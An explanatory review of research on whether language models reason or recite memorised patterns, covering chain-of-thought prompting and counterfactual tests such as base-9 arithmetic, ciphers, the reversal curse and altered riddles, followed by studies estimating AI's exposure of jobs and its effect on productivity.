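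They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't give a useful answer because he does not know what a stick or a bear is.

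Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had more systematic evidence from BERT, a Google language model that had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. BERT's score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that particular words no longer revealed the answers.

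In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) brought the argument to a much larger audience. Much of the paper is about other harms, including the prejudices that models pick up from the web, but its best-known passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. They argue that when the output seems coherent, readers are supplying the meaning themselves, because they are used to text that somebody meant. In the octopus story, A does this with the octopus's reply, "Cool idea, great job!"

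Bender and Koller apply their argument only to systems trained purely to predict text, and they accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with pictures. Colleagues pointed out that program code on the web includes tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system equipped to recognise those tests could learn from them what the code means. Developers now train models on images, people's ratings of answers and problems with checkable solutions, so the argument alone cannot show that a current chatbot has learned no meaning.

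A deeper reply is that text carries information about the world that produced it. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. From the network's internal activity, they could work out which squares were occupied and by which player. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. Othello is much simpler than the world, and the network had no contact with a physical board, so Bender and Koller could still say that it had not connected its symbols to anything. But the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that form gives no information about what produced it.

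Bender and Koller also say that to keep giving meaningful replies, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. That would be true of a lookup table like the one Block imagined, but a network that generalises doesn't need to store every case. GPT-3 had presumably never seen "screeghed", so "stitching together" is a poor description of how it produced the word. Bender and Koller allow that if a model trained only on text became an accurate translator, one might conclude that translation does not require understanding. On that view, good performance can never count as evidence of meaning. The argument may be right about meaning, but it is then little help in judging which tasks a model can do.

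The warning about readers has held up better. Anyone who took the Burringo sentence as proof that GPT-3 had grasped fast acceleration was reading some of that understanding into the text. Recent models can also still respond to a question's form rather than its meaning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of them, with extended reasoning switched off, answered 84.9 per cent of genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of versions with the trick removed. Questions with definite answers are the best protection against reading too much into fluent text, and language models were bad at answering them in 2020.

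### Writing out the steps

A simple change to the prompt greatly improved results. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of prompt. The usual kind contains a few example questions with their answers, and the new kind also includes the steps that lead to each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives the answer as 11, and the new one adds that 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11.

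The model then got a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After the standard examples, the model answered 27. After the examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. Nobody had retrained it between the two attempts.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, eight worked examples raised the score of the largest PaLM model from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent and that of GPT-3 from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent. Most models with fewer than 10 billion weights scored lower with the examples, because they wrote fluent but nonsensical steps. On single-step problems, the examples made little difference or slightly lowered scores. Other researchers soon found that a large model would often write out steps without any examples if the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step", according to *A Survey of Large Language Models*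 (2023).

Written steps might help because of how a language model produces text. It runs through a fixed series of calculations to produce each piece, adds that piece to the text, and runs through the series again. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the arithmetic in a single run. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", later runs take the 3 as input, and one of them only has to add 6. The text therefore stores intermediate results, and fifty pieces of working give the model fifty more runs than a bare answer would.

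Wei and colleagues checked whether the extra runs were enough by themselves. They prompted the models to write a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. They also tried asking for only the equation, and for the steps after the answer instead of before it. These are the GSM8K scores for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights:

| What the model writes | Problems solved |
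|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% |

The dots gave the models more computation but did not help. The steps helped only when they came before the answer, so the answer must have depended on them in some way. This suggests that extra computation is useful when the text carries the results of one stage to the next. The dots test is not conclusive, though, because nobody had trained the models to use dots.

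Wei and colleagues also examined the steps the models wrote out. Of 50 correct answers from LaMDA, all but one or two had sound steps. Of 50 wrong answers, 46 per cent had nearly correct steps with a small slip, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. On multiple-choice questions, the models more often reached the right answer through faulty steps. Wei and colleagues left open whether the models were actually reasoning. PaLM had become much better at reasoning in the behavioural sense, though it still failed more than two in five problems meant for schoolchildren.

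Written steps also helped with the kind of problem that had defeated the SCAN networks. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name. The examples had two words each, and the test names had up to four. The largest PaLM model failed on the longer names with standard prompting, but solved 63 per cent of the four-word names with written steps. Later in 2022, Denny Zhou and other Google researchers had a model break SCAN commands into smaller ones and solve those in order. After 14 worked examples, it got at least 99 per cent right, even on the test of longer sequences. With an ordinary chain of thought, the same model had got only about 16 per cent right on that test. SCAN had been on the web for years, so the model may have seen it in training, but memory alone would not explain such a large difference between prompting methods.

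Scores on GSM8K rose quickly after that. GPT-4 reached 92 per cent in March 2023, before the first reasoning models came out. But OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training data, so its score could partly reflect familiarity with that kind of question.

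## From 2023: Altered problems as a test for memorised answers

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much familiarity with the problems had helped GPT-4 on GSM8K, because the company had not published its training data. From 2023, many researchers tested for memorised answers without such data. They took problems that models solve well and changed them so that the same method gives a different answer. A model that uses the method should score about equally on both versions, while one that remembers the original answer should do worse on the altered version.

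### Adding in base 9

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the column to its right, so the number after 8 is 10. To add 27 and 35, we start with the units. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. We can check this in ordinary numbers. 27 is two nines and seven, or twenty-five, and 35 is three nines and five, or thirty-two. They add up to fifty-seven, which is six nines and three.

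In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62, so anyone who answers the base-9 question with that familiar sum gets it wrong. The method is the same except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit sums in each of five bases. These are the percentages it got right:

| Base | Answer directly | "Let's think step by step" | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
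|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 may have got these sums wrong because it ignored the instruction to use another base. To check, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes after a given one, and in base 9 it was right 90 per cent of the time. Most of its wrong sums must therefore have another cause. Unfamiliarity is a likely one, because GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the web contains far more examples of them than of base 9.

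The last column is evidence against pure memorisation. With sixteen examples in the prompt, GPT-4's base-9 score rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. It could not have improved like that if it had only memorised base-10 sums, so it must have had much of a general method for carrying that it did not reliably use. Wu and colleagues concluded that one model can both reason and recite, in varying proportions.

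Wu and colleagues found similar drops on ten other tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to work out what a short program would print. It got 73.5 per cent right in the programming language Python and 24.8 per cent in an invented version that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. The researchers expected people with enough time to cope with such changes, but did not test anyone.

### Ciphers and likely sentences

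In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked at what developers train models to do and predicted where the models would fail. A model trained to predict internet text should do better when the task is common in that text and when the right answer is likely text, even if neither affects the method for solving the problem.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back three places. A person who can decode one shift can decode any other. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and web forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on each of the other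 22 shifts, including 2 per cent on a shift of 2.

Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. With a shift of 12, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" came out as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The wording of the hidden sentence mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of sentences with their words scrambled. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

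P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first term on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second term makes no difference. A decoder that is unsure of some letters has several candidates left. Suppose the code fits the right sentence with weight 0.6 and a wrong one with weight 0.4, but the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying each weight by how common the sentence is gives a ratio of 0.6 to 4, so the right answer gets only 13 per cent of the probability.

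Results from sorting tasks support the point about common tasks. GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up far less often in web text. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82 and 80 per cent. McCoy and colleagues claimed that rare tasks are harder for models, not that they are impossible. In most of their tests, they asked for the answer without any working.

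Writing out intermediate steps helped models, but they still did better when the correct answer was a likely one. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had models decode single words in a shift cipher, letter by letter. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how likely the answer was. It also fell when the shift took more steps to decode, as it would if each step carried a small risk of error. This suggests that GPT-4 was working through a procedure, though unreliably, because looking up a stored answer takes the same effort for every shift. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the earlier tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

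### Facts learned in one direction

Anyone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented this director and film, along with many similar pairs, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained models further on sentences that gave the name first, then asked for the name from the description. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) summarises the result as the models giving the right name no higher probability than random words. Models had similar trouble with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

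This is mainly a failure to retrieve what the model learned in training, though it is often cited as a failure of logic. If the sentence about Barrington is in the prompt, a model can easily identify the film's director.

The direction of training seems to be the cause. Most language models are trained to predict text only forwards, so a sentence that starts with the name trains them to go from the name to the film but not back. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which is trained this way, with GLM, which is trained to fill gaps in text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama zero.

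More data alone does not solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare even in trillions of words of text, so many will appear in only one order. When they also trained models on reversed text, keeping names intact, the models did much better on reversal tasks.

### Numbers that do not matter

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the method to GSM8K by turning 100 of its questions into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. In a second version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted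 the five small kiwis and answered 185.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored about 95 per cent on the original questions and 95 per cent with new names and numbers, but 63 per cent with the irrelevant clauses. If it had been reciting stored answers, new numbers should have lowered its score sharply, so the irrelevant clauses must have exposed some other weakness. Perhaps it had a habit of using every number in the question, which nearly always works in school exercises.

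*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (2026) supports this explanation with a retest that used new irrelevant clauses written by Claude Opus 4.7. These clauses lowered accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. Filler that contained a number lowered it by 5 to 7 points, but filler without numbers had no detectable effect, so the extra length did not cause the loss. The 10-point loss is much smaller than GPT-4o's, but both the models and the clauses were different, so the gap is only a rough guide to progress.

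Children have the same habit. In 1980, a mathematics-teaching institute in Grenoble reported that it had asked 97 primary-school pupils the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and that 76 of them worked out an answer from the numbers.

### A dispute over letters

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver sees "efgh" change to "efgi" and has to say what "qrst" changes to. The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is "qrsu".

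Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 relied on its familiarity with the alphabet, so they tested people and GPT models on alphabets that had some letters out of order or were made of symbols. If "b" and "u" swap places, the letter after "t" is "b", and the answer becomes "qrsb". People did about as well as before, but the models' scores fell sharply.

Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered problems also tested counting, which language models were bad at. Finding the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run a short program to handle the positions, it performed about as well as people, though it still had to work out what the analogy required.

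The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the rule in an altered problem, so its low score without a program did not show that it had only memorised the usual problems. But the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study did not need a program, so the study is still good evidence that the models were less flexible than people when working unaided, though not that the models could not reason by analogy.

### Reading a drop in score

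The same two scores can have quite different explanations. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *m* of the original problems and solves the others by a method that works with probability *r*. If no remembered answer fits the altered problems, then

original score = m + (1 − m) × r

altered score = r

With scores of 90 per cent on the original problems and 60 per cent on the altered ones, *m* is 0.75, so the model would have remembered three quarters of the answers. But it may have remembered none of them, solved both sets by the same method, and scored lower on the altered problems because they are harder.

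A drop in score is therefore most informative when researchers have ruled out other causes. They need to know that the model understood the change, that the altered problem is no harder and still has one right answer, and that the gap is too large to be due to chance. If these conditions hold, the drop shows that the original score overstated how widely the model's method works, so an employer should not expect the same accuracy on unusual cases. The model may still have a method, and a score well above chance on the altered problems suggests that it does.

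A steady score on altered problems does not prove that a model is reasoning either. Wu and colleagues rewrote some logic problems by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones", and noticed that a model might undo the replacement and recall the original answer. Altered problems also lose their value once researchers publish them, because developers may then train models on them.

### Riddles without the trick

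Riddles suit this method because many are on the web with their answers. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. Fascendini and colleagues changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the puzzle because Monday is three days after Friday. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and asked each of nine models every question ten times. They also gave 100 people six questions each.

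The models solved 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones, while people improved from 50.5 to 80.5 per cent. The two groups did about equally well on average, so an overall score would have hidden this difference. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, nine times in ten they had answered as if the trick were still there.

The team also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to get the altered version wrong. This is stronger evidence than the drop alone, because it links errors on particular riddles to memory of those riddles.

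Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly but performed very differently on the altered versions. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 30.1 per cent, while Gemini's fell only from 97.8 to 91.1. A model can evidently memorise a riddle and still recognise when it has been changed.

The comparison with people was not quite even, because the people had no time limit while the team ran every model without extended reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these systems do when they can work through a question first. Some altered riddles are also odd questions. "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" invites a clever answer, although the intended one is a locksmith or anyone else with keys. The team accepted other answers that made logical sense, but a solver could reasonably expect a riddle there.

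Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, collected hundreds of similar results. Besides the reversal curse and altered word problems, they report that models can change their answers when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question or renames the variables in a program. The usual remedy is to train on altered examples, which works but is expensive and tends to help only with the kind of problem used in training. The survey also covers Apple's later study of logic puzzles, whose design other researchers disputed. Most of its evidence dates from 2025 or earlier. The collection also cannot be used to estimate how often models fail, because researchers looked for problems that would cause trouble. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may give some kinds of failure too much weight.

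### Lapses that people share

If irrelevant changes also throw people off, it seems unfair to treat such errors as proof that a machine cannot reason. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people make these errors in everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and people choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, the correct answer was "colder", but many people still chose "warmer".

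The 142 participants averaged 71 per cent, and dozens of language models tended to do worse on the same questions that people did. Small changes to a question had large effects. 79 per cent of people realised that coffee on the table would cool, but fewer than 1 per cent realised this about stew. Inattention doesn't explain this well, because people in a second group often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again.

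Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off some of the models' attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. Switching off the heads that responded most to details, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, made a model's pattern of answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to the relation between the objects had less effect. They concluded that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, and that if such errors show that models don't really reason, they show the same about people.

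The researchers acknowledge that some of the questions are ambiguous. People usually mention a stove for a reason, so a participant might assume that Ali means to heat the stew. That is a sensible reading of the story, even if it leads to the wrong answer here.

A genuine error, though, counts against both people and models. Someone who says that the coffee cools and the stew warms has not reached both answers by applying one rule about stoves, so at least one answer did not come from reasoning in the process sense. The same is true of a model, even when people make the same mistake. But one lapse is weak evidence of what either can do with more care. As Studdiford and Lupyan point out, the people who made these mistakes can step back and see that they were wrong. A fair test would give a model the same chance, which the riddle study did not.

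Their argument also covers only the errors that people and models share. The two best models they report, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above the participants, and their answers were less like people's. In the riddle study, people and models went wrong in opposite directions. Errors that people don't share are harder for an employer to anticipate, because managers learn where to check by watching people work. A manager who had seen GPT-4 decode messages with shifts of 1 and 3 would have had little reason to check a shift of 2.

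## From 2023: Estimates of how much work language models could do

While some researchers checked whether GPT-4 had memorised its answers, others estimated how much paid work it could speed up. Many later studies build on the estimate by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) in *GPTs are GPTs*. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. For each task in the US economy, they asked whether a worker could do it in half the time with a language model's help. They did not address whether the model reasons.

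### Scoring a task

The tasks came from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For example, one task for an online merchant is to email customers to confirm their orders. Raters were to picture a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's best language model, and to assume the model could take in about 2,000 words at a time.

A task counts as *directly exposed* if the model alone would at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. No loss of quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A task is *exposed through software* if the model alone would not save that much time, but someone could build a program around it that would. All other tasks are unexposed.

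Suppose two of the delivery coordinator's ten tasks are directly exposed, such as drafting letters to suppliers, and four more would be exposed only with software that connects the model to the warehouse's records. Her exposure is 20 per cent if we count only the first two and 60 per cent if we count all six. Eloundou and colleagues mostly used a middle measure that counts each task needing the software as half a task, which gives 40 per cent.

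By the middle measure, about 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19 per cent figure falls to 3 per cent if one assumes the model alone, and rises to 49 per cent if one assumes all the software that raters could imagine.

Both people and GPT-4 scored the tasks. The people were the researchers themselves and contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models. The researchers adjusted GPT-4's prompt until its labels agreed better with a sample of human ones. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81 per cent of tasks about whether the model alone would be enough. Because both gave this label to only about 15 per cent of tasks, they would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time if they had assigned it at random. On the broadest measure, they agreed on 82 per cent of tasks, well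 above the 50 per cent or so expected by chance.

Raters can agree on a label and still be wrong, as could Frey and Osborne's group when it labelled 70 occupations by hand. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but had little experience of most of the jobs.

The results nearly reverse earlier estimates of which work is safe from automation. Frey and Osborne had estimated about a 5 per cent chance that mathematicians' work could be automated. Ten years later, human raters judged all of a mathematician's tasks to be exposed on the broadest measure. Higher-paid jobs were generally more exposed, and 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks.

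The reversal comes partly from the change of question, since halving the time a mathematician needs is much easier than replacing the mathematician. But the raters also assumed a lot about the model. Their instructions included an example in which a computer scientist applies "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology. The instructions class this as directly exposed, on the grounds that the model can learn the theory in training and the worker can type in whatever else it needs. Other researchers were arguing about whether a model can do that with an unfamiliar idea. The scores across occupations do reflect some caution about this. Jobs that depend on critical thinking or science tended to score lower, while jobs that depend on programming or writing scored higher.

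### From exposed tasks to hours and jobs

Suppose the coordinator spends half her week on exposed tasks and the model halves the time they take. She gets only a quarter of her week back, and she is still involved in those tasks. The team acknowledges that the score does not distinguish between a model replacing workers and helping them.

The exposure measure also counts tasks rather than hours. Barbers scored fairly high, presumably because their listed tasks include ordering supplies and keeping accounts as well as cutting hair. A task can count as exposed even when law or custom keeps a person in charge of it. For instance, prescribing antihistamines counts as exposed through software, although, according to the instructions, a human still has to make the final decision.

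A more basic worry is that a job may not be a list of tasks. Some tasks depend on others, and competent workers do things that nobody writes down. Eloundou and colleagues accept that if the task lists misrepresent how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". They do not forecast how quickly employers would adopt the technology.

### Two early experiments

One of the example programs in the raters' instructions suggests live replies to customer service agents. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied such a program by following more than 5,000 support agents at a software company. The company gave its staff a tool, based on a version of GPT-3, that processed the conversation with the customer and suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Because the company introduced the tool to different agents at different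 times, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

Agents with the tool resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents gained 34 per cent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Each problem therefore took about 12 per cent less time on average, and about 25 per cent less for the novices, both well short of half. This is a reason not to read "exposed" as a measurement of time saved. It does not show that the exposure scores are too high in general, because the tool used an older model than the one the raters had in mind.

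The company had trained the tool on past conversations and information about which agents got the best results. The tool therefore passed on to beginners some of what the best agents already did, which didn't require the model to come up with ideas that no agent had had. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. When the tool was temporarily down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

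The second experiment involved more varied work. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks was about developing a new shoe, from thinking up ideas to writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more of these tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better. As in the support centre, the initially weakest workers gained most.

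The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would be likely to get it wrong. Consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but details in the interviews changed how to read it. Without AI, about 84 per cent of consultants got the right answer. With GPT-4, 60 to 70 per cent did, and the lower figure was for the group that had also been trained to use it. Graders still thought AI users' advice was better written and argued, whether or not it was correct.

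The team chose this task because GPT-4 was bad at it, so we can't infer from the result how often such tasks come up in consulting. But skilled people did not reliably notice when they were given one, and the shoe tasks and the brand task looked like equally ordinary consulting work. The models in both experiments are now several generations old, so as measurements of AI the experiments are mainly of historical interest, but one of them was used in a much-discussed forecast for the whole economy.

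### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would, over ten years, raise total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. He used Hulten's theorem, under which, for small changes, a saving on one task raises productivity in proportion to that task's share of the economy. If a task accounts for 5 per cent of all costs and becomes 14 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.7 per cent.

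The calculation multiplies four numbers:

- Work exposed to AI, weighted by pay, is 19.9 per cent of the total. This comes from the scores by Eloundou and colleagues.
- Employers will find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of the exposed work within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision.
- AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of those tasks. This is the average of the 14 per cent gain in customer support and a 40 per cent saving of time in an experiment on writing.
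- Labour makes up about 53.5 per cent of the cost of the affected work.

The first two give 0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046, so AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks. The last two give 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, a saving of 14.4 per cent on each task. Multiplying the results gives 0.0066, a gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year.

Acemoglu thought that even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested AI on what he calls *easy-to-learn* tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a fairly simple link between action and outcome. His examples include checking the identity of someone locked out of an account and writing a standard piece of code. A *hard-to-learn* task, such as diagnosing a persistent cough and choosing a treatment, has no agreed measure of success and depends on many details of the situation. A system cannot learn such a task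 from its own results, so it has to copy people who do it, and Acemoglu expected it to perform no better than their average.

Acemoglu's forecast depends partly on a view of how well models reason. He classed about a quarter of the exposed work as hard and assumed that AI would save only about a quarter as much there as on easy tasks, which lowered the ten-year gain from 0.66 to about 0.53 per cent. The gap between easy and hard tasks should shrink if models can work through unfamiliar cases, but models that mostly reproduce patterns from their training should be of little use where each case differs from the last.

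Even if AI removed the entire labour cost of the hard tasks in his calculation, the total would rise to only about 1.1 per cent, because he had already limited the calculation to 4.6 per cent of all work. So anyone who thinks that better reasoning will transform the economy has to argue mainly that it could expose more tasks to AI and make more of them worth automating.

Some tasks also fit neither the easy nor the hard category. The mathematics and programming problems that developers use to train reasoning models have a clear measure of success, but the link between each step and the result is complex.

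### Changing the inputs

The 23 per cent figure is the easiest to dispute. The vision study estimated the cost of building and running a separate image-recognition system for each task, and found that most tasks were too small to justify it. A company can use the same language model for many tasks without rebuilding it for each one. The vision study is therefore a weak guide to the figure for language models, though that figure is still below 100 per cent because a company has to connect the model to its records and check the output.

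The savings figure is also open to question, since both experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. In an Anthropic survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 26 per cent of US adults who use AI at work said a task took a quarter of the time or less with it. These are people's own impressions of tasks that AI is well suited to, so the average saving across exposed work is presumably much lower than 75 per cent, though it could still be well above 27 per cent.

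Here is the same formula with other values, keeping labour's share of costs at 53.5 per cent:

| Exposed work | Share worth automating | Labour cost saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 47% | 50% | 27% | 3.4% |
| 47% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |

The 47 per cent in the last two rows is the human raters' broadest estimate of the share of tasks exposed, counting those that depend on software they thought someone could build. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made a similar calculation in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), using other published estimates for the inputs. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's figure is at the bottom of that range, and the figure in the last row of the table is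 near the median.

Other critics object to the formula itself. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen criticised a draft that put the gain at 0.71 per cent. He objected that it ignores the benefits a new technology usually brings by shifting business from weak firms to better ones and by giving people new things to buy. He also thought it misleading to leave out faster scientific progress on the grounds that its benefits might take more than ten years to arrive.

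I find the objection about science the hardest to quantify, but it matters most if models can produce useful new ideas, because making today's tasks cheaper would then be only part of what they add. Hulten's theorem also becomes less accurate as changes get larger. When one task becomes nearly free, the work around it may limit output, or customers may want far more of the result. Either way, today's cost shares stop being a good guide.

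Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, also treats jobs as bundles of tasks but lets readers choose how capable AI will be and how widely employers will use it. Unemployment stays within its historical range under assumptions that at most double the normal rate of economic growth. When the assumptions produce faster growth than at any time in history, pay and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers even though society as a whole is much richer. The results vary this widely because they depend on readers' assumptions about AI, and the model cannot be used to determine which assumptions are correct.

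The 6.3 per cent productivity figure in the table could come from fewer people producing the same amount or from the same number producing more, so it isn't a count of jobs either.

### Newer scores

More recent measures are meant to cover some of what the 2023 scores left out. *The OECD AI exposure measure* is based on abilities instead of time saved. It compares what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical areas with what each occupation requires, and counts a small gap as high exposure. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of jobs in administration and routine information processing, which is much the same work as the routine cognitive tasks in the 2003 theory.

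The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had already used the scores by Eloundou and colleagues to choose which occupations to examine more closely in its job projections, according to the bureau's slides. In August 2026 it released *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which groups occupations from low to very high exposure. The categories combine three estimates of what AI could do with two measures of what people actually use it for, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Potential and actual use can differ widely. Anthropic calculated that language models could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while recorded use of its Claude models covered 33 per cent.

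The new categories still do not distinguish automation from help for the worker. The bureau warns against reading them as forecasts, and its own projections show why. It expects employment in computing and mathematical jobs to grow by 7 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and the number of data scientists to grow by 35 per cent, partly because of demand for AI systems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) give 3.5 per cent growth for all jobs. Unlike exposure scores, these projections estimate employment, though the judgements about demand behind them may turn out to be wrong.

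OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) tries to build such judgements into the classification. It asks whether AI can do a meaningful share of an occupation's tasks, whether a person is still central to delivering the work or answering for it, and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to absorb the time saved. Applied to 921 occupations, this gives four groups:

| Group | Share of US jobs | Examples |
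|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, software developers, teachers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

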